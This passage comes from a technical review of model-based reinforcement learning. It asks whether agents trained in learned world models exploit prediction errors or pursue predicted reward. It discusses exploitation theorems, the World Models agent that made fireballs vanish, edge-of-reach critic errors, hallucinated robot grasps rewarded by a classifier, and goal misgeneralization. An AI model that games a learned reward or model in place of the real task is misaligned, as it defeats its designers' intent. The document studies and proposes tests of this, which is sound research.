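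This construction doesn't work for dynamics. Probabilities cannot be negative and must sum to 1, so a transition model has no opposite to move towards. The paper gives a counterexample with two states and two actions, in which a different action earns the reward in each state. One policy always picks the rewarded action, another never does, and a third picks the same action in both states. The first earns the maximum under any dynamics, the second earns nothing and the third falls in between.

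The general guarantee fails here because the task has no pair of models that rank the policies differently. But this isn't exploitation, since no model of this task could mislead anyone about these three policies. The paper leaves open whether some condition guarantees safe but imperfect models on finite sets.

### The safe horizon

Tiny reversals may not matter in practice, so the paper also defines a relaxed version. Two models are ε-exploitable if some policy is better than another by more than ε in one model and worse by more than ε in the other. In the maze, the corridor is better by 0.48 in reality and the wall is better by 0.25 in the model, so reality and the model are ε-exploitable for any ε below 0.25.

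For rewards between 0 and 1, reversals larger than ε are impossible as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no longer than

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

where δ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces at any state and action. If ε is 1 and δ is 1 percent, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A simpler and stricter rule is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$.

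At Dreamer's effective horizon of about 333 steps, ruling out reversals larger than a tenth of the maximum return requires the model to misplace at most about 0.03 percent of the probability anywhere. If the model treats a single wall as open, δ is 1, and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε steps even if every other prediction is perfect.

The guarantee is as pessimistic as Lemma 1 was. The paper compares one set of dynamics with four others in a three-state problem where the maximum return is 10, using policies that take the first action with the same probability in every state:

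| The second model | δ | Largest actual reversal | Largest reversal the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every policy the same return | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Blurs the dynamics but keeps the ranking | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Reverses the ranking for some policies | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Reverses the ranking throughout | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The last model is more accurate than the third by the measure δ, but its reversal is more than six times as large.

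### What the definition leaves out for Dreamer

The definition of exploitation holds the reward function fixed and varies only the dynamics. That suits an agent whose designers wrote the reward function, but Dreamer's actor is scored by a learned reward head. In the two-option example the dynamics are perfect and only the reward head is wrong, so by the paper's definitions the actor faces a hackable reward function and not an exploitable model. (In this report's terms, both kinds of mistake lead to model exploitation.)

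An actor trained in imagination therefore faces reversals from both the learned dynamics and the reward head. Removing one source doesn't remove the other, since an agent with perfect dynamics can still have a reward head that predicts too much reward for gravel. The paper proves that every exploitable pair of models has a matching pair of reward functions that reverses the same two policies, but that the converse can fail. If one reward function rewards the first action and another rewards the second, regardless of the state, they rank some policies in opposite orders, and no change to the dynamics could produce that reversal.

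The main theorem's proof works with returns and not directly with dynamics, so it appears to extend to a model that gets both dynamics and rewards wrong. The safe horizon also extends. Its proof sets the reward error to zero in Lobel and Parr's exact bound, and keeping that error gives a limit on reversals for an agent with a learned reward head.

All these results compare the model's predicted reward with the environment reward. A perfect model would predict tampered reward without error, so the ordinary-error view does not explain cases where the environment reward itself is wrong.

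### Whether the results conflict

Lemma 1 and the exploitation theorem seem to conflict on whether a good enough model is safe, but they are compatible because they concern different quantities. Lemma 1 bounds the gap between a policy's predicted and real return. The theorem concerns whether the model ranks every pair of policies correctly, and a very small error can reverse the order of two policies that are almost equally good.

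If no policy's predicted return is off by more than *G*, then for any two policies the model ranks in the wrong order, the real difference in return and the model's predicted difference add up to at most 2*G*. In the maze they add up to 0.48 + 0.25 = 0.73, which is exactly the model's error in the return of walking into the wall. Shrinking *G* limits the size of reversals, but it eliminates them completely only if the returns of distinct policies differ by some minimum amount. A finite list of policies with unequal returns has such a minimum, but a continuous family does not. A model ranks the finite list correctly if all its errors are below half the minimum.

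The ordinary-error view is therefore consistent with the theorem if it claims only that a better model reduces the harm from pursuing predicted reward. The theorem rules out only the stronger claim that some imperfect model would remove the problem. A more serious objection to the view concerns the kind of accuracy it requires. Both guarantees depend on the model's worst error anywhere, but its training loss measures average error on recorded experience, and the actor's training favours behaviour whose reward the model overestimates.

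*RENEW* follows from this. Bhamidipaty and colleagues accept that exploitation is essentially unavoidable but expect it to concentrate where the model is uncertain, so they repair the model there. Their method generates pairs of imagined rollouts from uncertain states, asks which looks more physically realistic, and trains the dynamics on the answers. On 10×10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, compared with 93.2 percent when they chose the starting states at random. In these tests, the answers came from a program that knew the true dynamics, not from people. The gains are also in prediction, so the claim that actors trained in the repaired model would exploit it less is an inference.

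They also warn against asking people which rollout does better at the task, because a person may well choose the one that reaches the goal in three steps by going through the wall. A reward model trained on that choice would reinforce the exploitation.

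## Do actors exploit the model when prediction and reality come apart?

The exploitation theorem proves that an imperfect model ranks some policies in the wrong order, but not that training finds those policies. Researchers have investigated whether it does by training an agent on a model's predictions and then testing it in the environment that the model imitates.

### A policy that put out fireballs

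The best-known case comes from the 2018 paper *World Models*, in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a video game. The game was Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, which is a research version of the shooter Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent moves left and right to avoid them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The benchmark counts as solved when an agent averages 750 over 100 games.

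Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the agent would die. The controller, which corresponds to Dreamer's actor, was a single linear layer with 1,088 weights. An evolutionary algorithm tested many settings of those weights inside the model and favoured those that lasted the most steps before the model predicted the agent's death. The model had no reward head, so the death prediction served as the reward signal.

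In early experiments, the agent found a way to move that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the trick partly to the controller's access to the recurrent network's hidden state, which is effectively the memory of the imagined game's engine. A human player sees only the screen. Because each action affects the next hidden state, the controller can learn movements that put the network in a state from which it predicts no fireball. Dreamer's actor also receives the latent state, and its actions help determine the next one.

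Their remedy was to make the model noisier. The recurrent network outputs a mixture of several bell curves, so it can represent separate possibilities such as a monster firing or holding its fire, and the program samples from that mixture. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and played 100 real games with each:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
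|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

In the real game, a random policy scored 210 ± 108, and the best agent on the public leaderboard scored 820 ± 58. The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model therefore played the real game no better than the random policy. Choosing the temperature with the highest imagined score would have selected the controller that did worst in the real game of the five.

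The low-temperature failures are not quite exploitation, because almost any policy succeeds. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, because the model never samples the outcome in which a fireball forms. Almost every policy therefore earns a perfect score, which gives the evolutionary algorithm no basis for selecting among them, and the controller learns nothing useful. The fireball trick is a clearer case of exploitation, because only particular movements worked and optimization found them.

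Noise makes such tricks harder to find, since a movement that relies on the network's exact response stops working when the response varies. It also makes the imagined game harder than the real one, because fireballs swerve and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller survived longer in the real game than in the model it had trained in. At 1.30, its scores in the real game were lower but more consistent.

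None of this suggests that the controller was trying to maximize its predicted survival. The controller was a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up, so it could not compare possible futures. *AI Finds A Way* describes such an agent as one that "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network", but in this experiment the evolutionary algorithm did the optimizing and produced the controller.

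### Rewards for states that never occur

A flawed model can also mislead by predicting too little reward. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates this with a simple game called Shooter, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen fires at three targets. Each shot gives a reward of −1, a hit gives 10 and a bullseye gives 20, and the explosion shows whether the hit was a bullseye.

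The dynamics model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous screen. If the patch is too small to include the bullet below a target, the model draws a garbled explosion when the bullet hits. This garbled screen never appears in the game, so recordings of the game don't determine what reward it should get, and a reward function could give it any value and still be right about every real screen.

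Talvitie argues that the best prediction is 20, since the player has in effect hit a bullseye. The general version of this idea runs the model and the game side by side with the same actions. After $t$ steps the game is in state $s_t$ and the model is in state $z_t$. The average error in predicted return over $T$ steps then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|Q_T - \hat Q_T|\,\big] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,|R(s_t,a_t) - \hat R(z_t,a_t)|\,\big]$$

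where $Q_T$ is the real return, $\hat Q_T$ is the predicted one, and $R$ and $\hat R$ are the real and predicted rewards. No term measures whether $z_t$ resembles $s_t$. A model could draw nonsense for twenty steps and still support good decisions, provided that the rewards matched. The result assumes a deterministic game and rollouts whose actions don't depend on the current state.

Talvitie tested this with a planner that ran 50 random rollouts of 20 steps for each possible action before every move. With the small patch, planning failed when it used a hand-written reward function that was correct for every real screen. The function gave points only for a proper explosion, which the model never produced, so firing appeared to lose 1 point and gain none. Planning also did poorly with a reward model trained on real screens. With a reward model trained on the dynamics model's own screens, using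 the real game's rewards as labels, planning did about as well as it did with a perfect model. For this last result, Talvitie also had to train the dynamics model on its own rollouts to keep them stable.

The planner followed the predicted rewards exactly and still missed real reward that was easy to get. A gap between imagined and real performance therefore doesn't always mean the agent is chasing reward that doesn't exist.

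Dreamer's reward head has the same problem. It trains on latent states the encoder inferred from real observations, but in imagination it scores states the dynamics predictor produced. Training pulls the predictor's output towards the encoder's one step ahead, so ten steps into a rollout, the states may be unlike any in the head's training data. Talvitie's remedy would be to run the predictor along recorded actions and train the head on the states it reaches, using the recorded rewards as labels. In an unpredictable environment, though, an imagined sequence can differ from the recording without being wrong, so some of the labels would be misleading.

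### Failure with perfect dynamics

If the gap between prediction and reality is ordinary model error, a perfect model should close it. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on offline methods that learn a dynamics model from fixed recordings, start short rollouts from recorded states, and train an actor and critic on the results. These methods usually subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain, to keep the actor away from the model's errors.

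Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. This removed model uncertainty, so the penalties fell to zero. The table gives some of the scores, averaged over six runs, where 100 is roughly an expert's performance. The first two columns of scores are for MOBILE, the strongest existing method, and the last is for RAVL, their own method.

| Simulated robot and recordings | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
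|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

The score fell by 84 to 96 percent on five of the nine sets of recordings, but two of the Halfcheetah scores hardly changed.

The cause lies in how the critic learns. It scores a state and action together, and each update moves that score towards the reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state:

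$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

Suppose every rollout lasts ten steps and some state is exactly ten steps from the nearest recorded one. A rollout can reach that state only on its last step. The critic's estimate of the state's value helps set the target for the step before, but no rollout continues from that state, so no update corrects the estimate. Sims and colleagues call such states "edge-of-reach". If the critic overestimates the value of one, the error spreads back through earlier states, and the actor learns to favour actions that lead towards it.

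They checked this explanation against the obvious alternative, that the actor had found states with falsely high rewards. The sampled rewards would have had to be around 100 million to account for the critic's enormous estimates, but they stayed below 10 and never exceeded the true rewards.

Sims and colleagues showed the behaviour in a toy task, where an agent moves on a flat plane with known dynamics and reward, in rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to head toward places where the critic had no data, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states and performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary state at the edge, regardless of the reward function. When the researchers supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 percent of the states in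 training, the agent learned the task.

This is a problem for two of the four views. The guarantee behind the ordinary-error view assumes that training finds the policy with the highest return in the model, but here training found a bad policy even though the model had no errors. The actor also didn't pursue predicted reward, if that means the reward head's output. Every reward it received was correct, and it learned to leave the rewarding area because of the critic's estimate. The view that an actor pursues whatever the model predicts is rewarding fits this case only if the critic's estimates count as the model's predictions.

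Dreamer's rollouts have the same structure. With DreamerV3's discount and λ and a fifteen-step rollout, the critic's estimate for the last imagined state has a weight of about 0.47 in the first state's return. If that last state never appears earlier in another rollout, training in imagination never corrects the estimate. Online training keeps adding new starting states, which should help, but Sims and colleagues studied only the offline case.

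RAVL trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates. These estimates tend to differ for states that none of the critics has trained on, so the lowest is pessimistic where the problem arises. Sims and colleagues also applied RAVL to DreamerV2 on a benchmark of recorded camera images and report the best results to date on that benchmark. They think the older uncertainty penalties worked partly by accident, because a learned model is usually least certain far from the recordings, where most edge-of-reach states lie.

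### Robot policies that succeed only in imagination

Some robotics groups now train much larger networks in imagination. Their policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. Such a policy usually learns by imitating demonstrations. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) then improves it by reinforcement learning inside a video model that generates the camera images that would follow each movement.

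A small image classifier supplies the predicted reward, giving each generated frame 1 if the task appears complete and 0 if it doesn't. The video model produces eight frames at a time and bases each batch partly on frames it has just generated, so early mistakes grow. In one example, the generated video shows the gripper picking up an object, but the same movements fail to grasp it on the real robot. The classifier rewards the generated frames, so training reinforces the failed grasp.

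Jiang and colleagues use three remedies. First, they always give the video model the episode's opening frame so that the scene doesn't drift. Second, they start some rollouts just before the point where the policy tends to fail, so the model has to predict only the decisive contact between gripper and object, not the long approach. In their illustration, a rollout from the beginning wrongly shows success, while one that starts just before the contact correctly shows the failure. Third, they collect new recordings with the improved policy and update the video model once, partway through training.

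The table gives success rates in percent. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark that stands in for reality, and the policies began with one demonstration per task. The two real arms made 30 attempts at each of three tasks. WMPO is an earlier method that trains the same kind of policy in a video model without these remedies.

| Method | LIBERO, four-suite average | LIBERO, long tasks only | Franka arm | Piper arm |
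|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5 | 13.8 | 51.1 | 15.5 |
| WMPO | 50.9 | 13.8 | 64.5 | 18.9 |
| WoVR | 69.5 | 35.8 | 80.0 | 28.9 |

Imagined practice without the remedies never made the policy worse than imitation alone, in any suite or on any real task, but it didn't help on the long tasks. This failure is much milder than those in VizDoom or with the edge-of-reach states. One likely reason is that the policy already imitated competent behaviour and the video model had learned from that policy's own attempts, so training began where the predictions were fairly good.

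The comparison with WMPO doesn't isolate the effect of the remedies, because the two methods also use different video models. Jiang and colleagues removed some of the remedies one at a time on two LIBERO suites. The full method averaged 82.5 percent. Starting every rollout from the beginning of the episode lowered the average to 79.7, and replacing the new recordings with an equal number from the original policy lowered it to 77.5. WMPO averaged 66.6 on the same suites, so the steadier video model probably accounts for much of the difference, although no experiment tested its effect on the policy separately.

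The second remedy brings WoVR closer to Dreamer's short rollouts from recorded states. Short rollouts limit the growth of prediction errors, but the critic has to estimate more of the return, which is how the edge-of-reach problem arises. WoVR avoids a critic by comparing whole rollouts within a group and reinforcing those that score above the group's average, so it depends more on the video model staying accurate over many steps.

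The clearest sign of exploitation in these experiments is that, before the video model's update, the policy's success rate in imagination could keep rising while its success rate in the test environment lagged behind. After the update, the two rates moved closer together. So some of what the policy learned earned reward only in the video model. These results can't show whether the policy was aiming at the classifier's output, which it never receives as an input. A habit of closing the gripper slightly too early would produce the same gap if the video model rendered early grasps as successful.

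### Paying less for doubtful successes

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the video model unchanged and adjust the reward. They train another network to estimate how unreliable each eight-frame segment is. For its training labels, they generate video from recorded actions and compare it with what the camera really saw, in terms of appearance, depth and motion, with a separate score for image quality. The result is a score $H$ between 0 and 1, which reduces the reward:

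$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

With α at 0.3, an apparent success with an unreliability score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.85 instead of 1. One with the worst possible score still gets 0.7, while an accurately predicted failure gets 0. The adjustment can favour a believable success over a doubtful one, but at this setting it can't rank a false success below a true failure. It also relies on another learned network, and training could lead the policy to exploit that network's mistakes.

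The unreliability scores seem accurate. People labelled 50 generated segments and judged 18 of them to be hallucinated. Given one hallucinated and one faithful segment, the network gave the hallucinated one the worse score about 94 percent of the time. Ranking by image quality alone was right 31 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture is little evidence that the prediction is true.

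The effect on the policies was mixed. After 200 training steps, these were the LIBERO success rates with α at 0.3:

| Suite | Without the adjustment | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Object | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Goal | 64.0 | 61.6 |

Raising α to 1 increased the Goal suite's score to 66.2 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to more severe hallucination in that suite's rollouts, but choosing α for each suite based on the resulting score will tend to overstate the method's performance.

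The column without the adjustment shows their own reproduction of WoVR, with the video model trained once and then frozen. It reached 49.6 percent on the Object suite, whereas Jiang and colleagues report 76.2 percent for their version without the update. Differences in training set-up can evidently matter far more than the adjustment does.

Chen and colleagues also tested their policies on a real G1 robot. Each policy made 20 attempts at putting a tissue in a box and 20 at hanging headphones on a stand. The imitation policy succeeded in 27 of its 40 attempts, WoVR in 29 and HaWMPO in 32. The difference of five successes between HaWMPO and the imitation policy could easily be due to chance.

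## Does the trained actor aim at predicted reward or repeat what was reinforced?

The exploitation experiments don't show whether a trained policy is pursuing a goal or repeating a habit. A more direct test is to change only the model's predictions and see whether the policy's behaviour changes accordingly.

### Editing the reward head

Suppose a researcher trains a Dreamer agent to collect iron ore, then changes the reward head so that it predicts 0 for iron and 1 for coal. A frozen actor would keep collecting iron because it doesn't use the reward head to choose actions, but after retraining in imagination it should start collecting coal. PlaNet, which plans with the reward head at each decision, would switch immediately.

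Holders of all four views have to accept the result for the frozen actor, since it follows from how the program is built. They would explain the retrained actor differently:

- If the actor pursues whatever the model predicts is rewarding, the change should show up wherever the actor meets coal or iron.
- If reward only reinforces behaviour, as Turner argues, retraining should change the actor in the situations that the imagined rollouts cover and may leave old habits in place elsewhere.
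- The agents of Ring and Orseau or Everitt and colleagues would switch without retraining, because they plan at every decision.
- On the ordinary-error view, the edit is a reward error of known size. The frozen actor keeps its real return, and the retrained one loses at most what the error bounds allow.

Even with retraining, the actor's choices take time to change. Suppose the two-option actor has learned to pick B 99 percent of the time, and B's predicted reward then drops from 1.5 to 0. With a step size of 1, the actor needs about 110 exact gradient updates to return to choosing both options equally often. Starting from 90 percent, it needs about 14. A thoroughly trained actor can therefore keep choosing an option for which the head now predicts zero reward.

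Two methods come close to the retraining half of the test. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), an agent first explores without a task and builds a world model. When it is later given a reward function, it fits a new reward predictor to the model's latent states and trains an actor on the predicted rewards in imagination. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses the same procedure for any reward function, with no further data collection. The reward predictor therefore influences training, but in both methods the task actor is new and has no previously reinforced behavior to overcome.

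*CoinRun* (2023) retrained an agent that had learned on game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted its rewards equally well. The agent estimated both reward functions, and a person picked the right one by choosing between images. After training for 100,000 more steps on the chosen estimate, with no reward from the environment, the agent went for the coin. This retraining took place in the game, not in imagination.

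Psychologists run a similar test on animals, called outcome devaluation. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes experiments that pair a food with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride. Animals typically then stop seeking the food, but extensively trained animals often keep performing the action that used to produce it. Researchers call this persistent behaviour habitual, and call behaviour that changes with the outcome's value goal-directed.

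A frozen Dreamer actor would fail the animal test, but we would learn very little from that failure. The animal experiences the food's new value before it chooses again, while the frozen actor gets no information about the edited reward head. (Gwern's recurrent network could switch levers with frozen weights only because it received its rewards as input.) A fair test must let the actor learn about the change in one situation and then measure its behavior in another.

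### An intact reward head and a forgotten skill

In one experiment, the reward head's predictions stayed accurate but the actor's behaviour changed. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 agents on four small grid-world tasks in sequence: unlocking a door, crossing a walled room, getting past lava and moving between two rooms. The agents kept all their recordings, so they continued to practise the old tasks in imagination while they learned new ones.

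All three runs lost the same one of the four skills, crossing the walled room. Average returns on that task ended at 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the pass mark of 0.6, while the other tasks stayed at about 0.8 or higher.

Nijjer had predicted that the reward head would forget selectively. The test compared the head's average prediction at steps where the agent had really succeeded with its average at steps that earned nothing:

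$$D = \bar r_{\text{success}} - \bar r_{\text{no reward}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{D_{\text{end of the sequence}}}{D_{\text{end of that task's training}}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is an average of predicted rewards. A retention of 1 means that the head still separates success from failure as well as it did when the agent finished learning the task. For the forgotten task, the three values were 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01. The head also did well on the worsened actor's own recent episodes, where $D$ was 0.87, compared with 0.90 on selected episodes. It did not predict reward for failures. The critic's average estimate for old-task states rose from 0.84 to 0.91.

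This counts against a strong reading of "seeks predicted reward", in which the actor does things because the model predicts reward for them. The model still correctly predicted reward for crossing the room, and the actor had continued to train on that prediction, yet the behaviour decayed. In the exploitation experiments, by contrast, agents pursued imagined reward that wasn't real.

The evidence is weaker against an actor with an internal goal, because such an actor could forget how to reach the goal while still aiming at it. The latent states also shifted as the world model kept learning. When Nijjer froze an actor that had mastered one task and let the world model train on the next, the actor's return on the first task fell to 0, 0 and 0.07 in the three runs. The reward head keeps up with these shifts because it trains along with the encoder, but a copy of its prediction inside the actor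 might not have.

Nijjer's next experiment removed the shifting by freezing the whole world model and retraining only the actor. Both methods started from the same recorded states of the forgotten task, had 20,000 updates and collected no new experience:

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Dreamer update in imagination | Reached 0.84, then fell back to 0.38 | Collapsed to 0 | Never exceeded 0.57 |
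| Imitation of the actor's own best imagined rollouts | Recovered to 0.85 | Recovered to 0.92 | Recovered to 0.85 |

The collapsed run also damaged a skill the agent had retained, which dropped to 0.08. The imitation method generates rollouts with the current actor, scores them with the frozen reward head and critic, and trains the actor to copy the actions in the best-scoring quarter. It passed the recovery mark of 0.75 after 2,000, 3,500 and 7,500 updates.

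It is unclear why reinforcement learning failed here. Nijjer lists three possible explanations but tested none of them. The critic may overrate states that imagined rollouts never follow to a real outcome, and its estimates feed into the return. Noisy updates may disturb weights that several skills share, which would be consistent with the collapsed run. Or the failure may be related to the loss of learning ability that other researchers have found in networks after long training on changing data.

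The first explanation has some indirect support from Nijjer's attempts to score rollouts. One scoring rule preferred rollouts that wandered about and ended in a state the critic liked to rollouts that reached the goal. The rule that worked gives a large bonus to rollouts that collect predicted reward:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t p_t\,\hat r_t, \qquad \text{score} = 10\cdot\mathbf 1[G > 0.3] + G + \gamma^H p_H\, v(s_H)$$

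$G$ is the discounted predicted reward over a rollout of $H$ steps, $p_t$ is the probability that the imagined episode is still running at step $t$, and the term with 10 applies only if $G$ exceeds 0.3. Suppose one rollout reaches the goal at step 10, where the head predicts 0.9, and the episode ends. Another collects no reward and finishes in a state that the critic values at 0.95. At a discount of 0.997, the first is worth 0.87 without the bonus and the second 0.91, so the second scores higher. With the bonus, the successful rollout scores 10.87.

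Imitation uses predicted reward too, since the head and critic determine what the actor copies. Nijjer's result is evidence about how well each kind of update turns an accurate prediction into behaviour. The gradient argument gives the average direction of the standard update, but it doesn't guarantee that a series of noisy updates will produce a useful policy.

Nijjer also ran the imitation method throughout training, and all three runs retained all four skills. On the lava task, the first version mistakenly kept scoring rollouts after the imagined episode had ended, so the agent had walked into the lava in between 10 and 38 percent of the rollouts it copied. The three agents passed the lava task in 27, 19 and 42 percent of later evaluations. With the corrected rule, they passed in 95, 100 and 67 percent. Their behaviour depended on which rollouts the scoring rule had reinforced, as one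 would expect from Turner's account.

This is a single-author preprint with three runs per experiment, a 17-million-parameter agent and simple grid worlds. Nijjer acknowledges the small scale, makes no claims about larger domains, and notes that two runs with the same random seed can give quite different results. A strength of the study is that Nijjer set the predictions and criteria for success before each experiment and reported the predictions that failed, including the one about the reward head.

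Similar forgetting occurred in a larger robotics experiment whose world model never changed. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) froze a general-purpose robot policy and trained a small module to steer it. As the module learned new tasks, success on the tasks the policy already knew fell by 30.8 percentage points. Unlike Nijjer's actor, the module had no practice on the old tasks, so its forgetting is less surprising. When the researchers also trained it to match its earlier behaviour on imagined states from those tasks, success ended 1.6 points above where it began. This rehearsal used no reward predictions, so it shows that copying behaviour can preserve a skill but does not test what a reward head contributes.

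### When the actor and critic learn different things

Older experiments show that an actor need not adopt the preferences of the network that helps train it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner likewise went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

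They then compared the CoinRun agent's actor with its critic. The critic valued positions near the wall at the end of the level most highly, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An actor with the same preference would have stopped at the wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. It had learned to move right rather than to seek the wall, and neither it nor the critic had learned to value the coin.

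jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, point out that the agent doesn't use the value estimate to choose its actions, so the two can diverge. A Dreamer agent could likewise have a reward head that had learned to recognize coins and an actor that had only learned to run right.

These model-free agents, however, learned with PPO from rewards in the game, without a world model, so the result may not carry over to Dreamer. Dreamer's actor depends more on learned predictions for its training signal, which might keep its behavior closer to those predictions. But imagined rollouts start from recorded states, so if the coin was always at the end of the level in the recordings, it will usually be there in imagination too.

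*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximizing average return can leave an agent with the wrong goal if situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough. For example, if the coin is away from the end in one level out of a thousand, an agent that ignores it loses at most 0.1 percent of its return. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved how often agents went for it. An experiment on Dreamer therefore has to control how often such situations appear in training.

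### An experiment that could decide

A literature search in October 2026 found no test of goal misgeneralization, reward revaluation or internal reward representation in a Dreamer-type actor, although such a test may exist. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) changed the environment's rewards for DreamerV2 and PlaNet, but DreamerV2's reward predictions were wrong afterwards, so the results don't separate the actor's behavior from the errors in predicted reward.

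Among studies that looked inside a Dreamer-type agent, the closest to this question is *Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026), which examined small DreamerV3 world models on three control tasks. A linear readout of the model's memory could detect whether the model had been surprised repeatedly in recent steps. Removing the corresponding direction from the memory changed the readout more than removing any of 50 random directions did. But the experiment didn't test what an actor aims at, because the readout measured surprise, not reward, and the agent acted randomly during data collection.

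*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) went further with a different kind of agent. The researchers located the agent's plans in its memory and overwrote them with worse ones, which the agent then carried out. Researchers could use the same technique to look for a reward target inside a Dreamer actor.

An experiment to settle this question needs two outcomes that earned the same environment reward in training but have different predicted rewards at test. A researcher could train DreamerV3 agents in many small mazes, each containing a blue box and a green box. Opening either one gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The boxes' positions vary, so neither colour goes with a particular direction or distance.

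The researcher would then freeze each agent, place it at a fork equally far from the boxes, and record how often it chooses each one. A tiny difference in predicted reward can determine an actor's choice, so the split may be uneven and each agent needs its own baseline.

Next comes the edit. The researcher freezes the encoder and dynamics, so that the latent states can't shift, and retrains the reward head to predict 1 for blue and 0 for green. The environment still gives 1 for both. The actor and critic then train on the edited head in imagination, but only from states right beside a box and in rollouts too short to reach a fork. Finally, the researcher freezes the actor and returns it to the fork:

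| Agent | At the fork just after the edit | At the fork after practice beside the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that uses the reward head at each decision | Chooses blue | Chooses blue |
| Actor that aims at predicted reward | Old split | Chooses blue |
| Actor that repeats what was reinforced | Old split | Old split |

If the actor uses an internal estimate of which outcomes are worth reaching, practice beside the boxes should change that estimate and therefore its choice at the fork. If it has separate habits for separate situations, it should avoid the green box up close but still approach it from a distance. Both boxes give the same environment reward, so that reward can't explain a switch to the blue one.

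A switch could also happen without any representation of reward. The actor uses the same weights in every situation, so training it to turn away from green up close might weaken its approach to green from a distance. The researcher could check this with mazes where reaching blue requires a detour the agent has never taken, since a tendency to avoid green wouldn't be enough to find the way. The researcher could also find where the actor's layers encode the predicted reward of each box, swap the two values, and see whether the choice reverses more often than after random edits of the same size.

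Changing only the rewards would not show whether the actor plans. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that an agent can adapt to new rewards without simulating the future if it has stored which states it usually reaches from each situation. Changing which corridor leads to which box, while keeping the rewards the same, would distinguish this agent from one that plans. Both would count as aiming at predicted reward, so this second test would only show how the actor does so.

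The number of independently trained agents matters more than the number of trials at the fork, because Nijjer's runs varied so much. If the edit had no effect and each agent were equally likely to shift either way, three agents would all shift towards blue one time in eight, and five agents one time in 32.

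## Does real experience bring the predictions back into line?

The experiment with the blue and green boxes works only if the researcher freezes the world model. An agent that kept collecting experience would soon record that both boxes give a reward of 1, and training on those recordings would undo the edit to its reward head. So in ordinary online training, how long an actor can pursue a falsely predicted reward depends on how quickly new recordings correct the prediction.

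### How many visits a correction takes

In the two-option example, the reward head predicts 1.5 for B although B pays nothing. Suppose the prediction behaves like an average, and the 1.5 carries the weight of ten observations. That weight need not come from real visits to B, since it can also stand for how strongly the head generalizes from similar states. Each real choice of B adds a reward of 0, so after $n$ choices the prediction is

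$$\hat r_B(n) = \frac{10 \times 1.5 + n \times 0}{10+n} = \frac{15}{10+n}$$

After five choices of B, its predicted reward equals A's 1.0. After the sixth it is 0.94, and imagined practice begins to favour A. An actor that picks B 99 percent of the time makes six such choices in about six episodes. It won't switch at once, because a firm habit changes slowly, but each further choice of B lowers the prediction (to 0.5 after twenty in total) and strengthens the push towards A.

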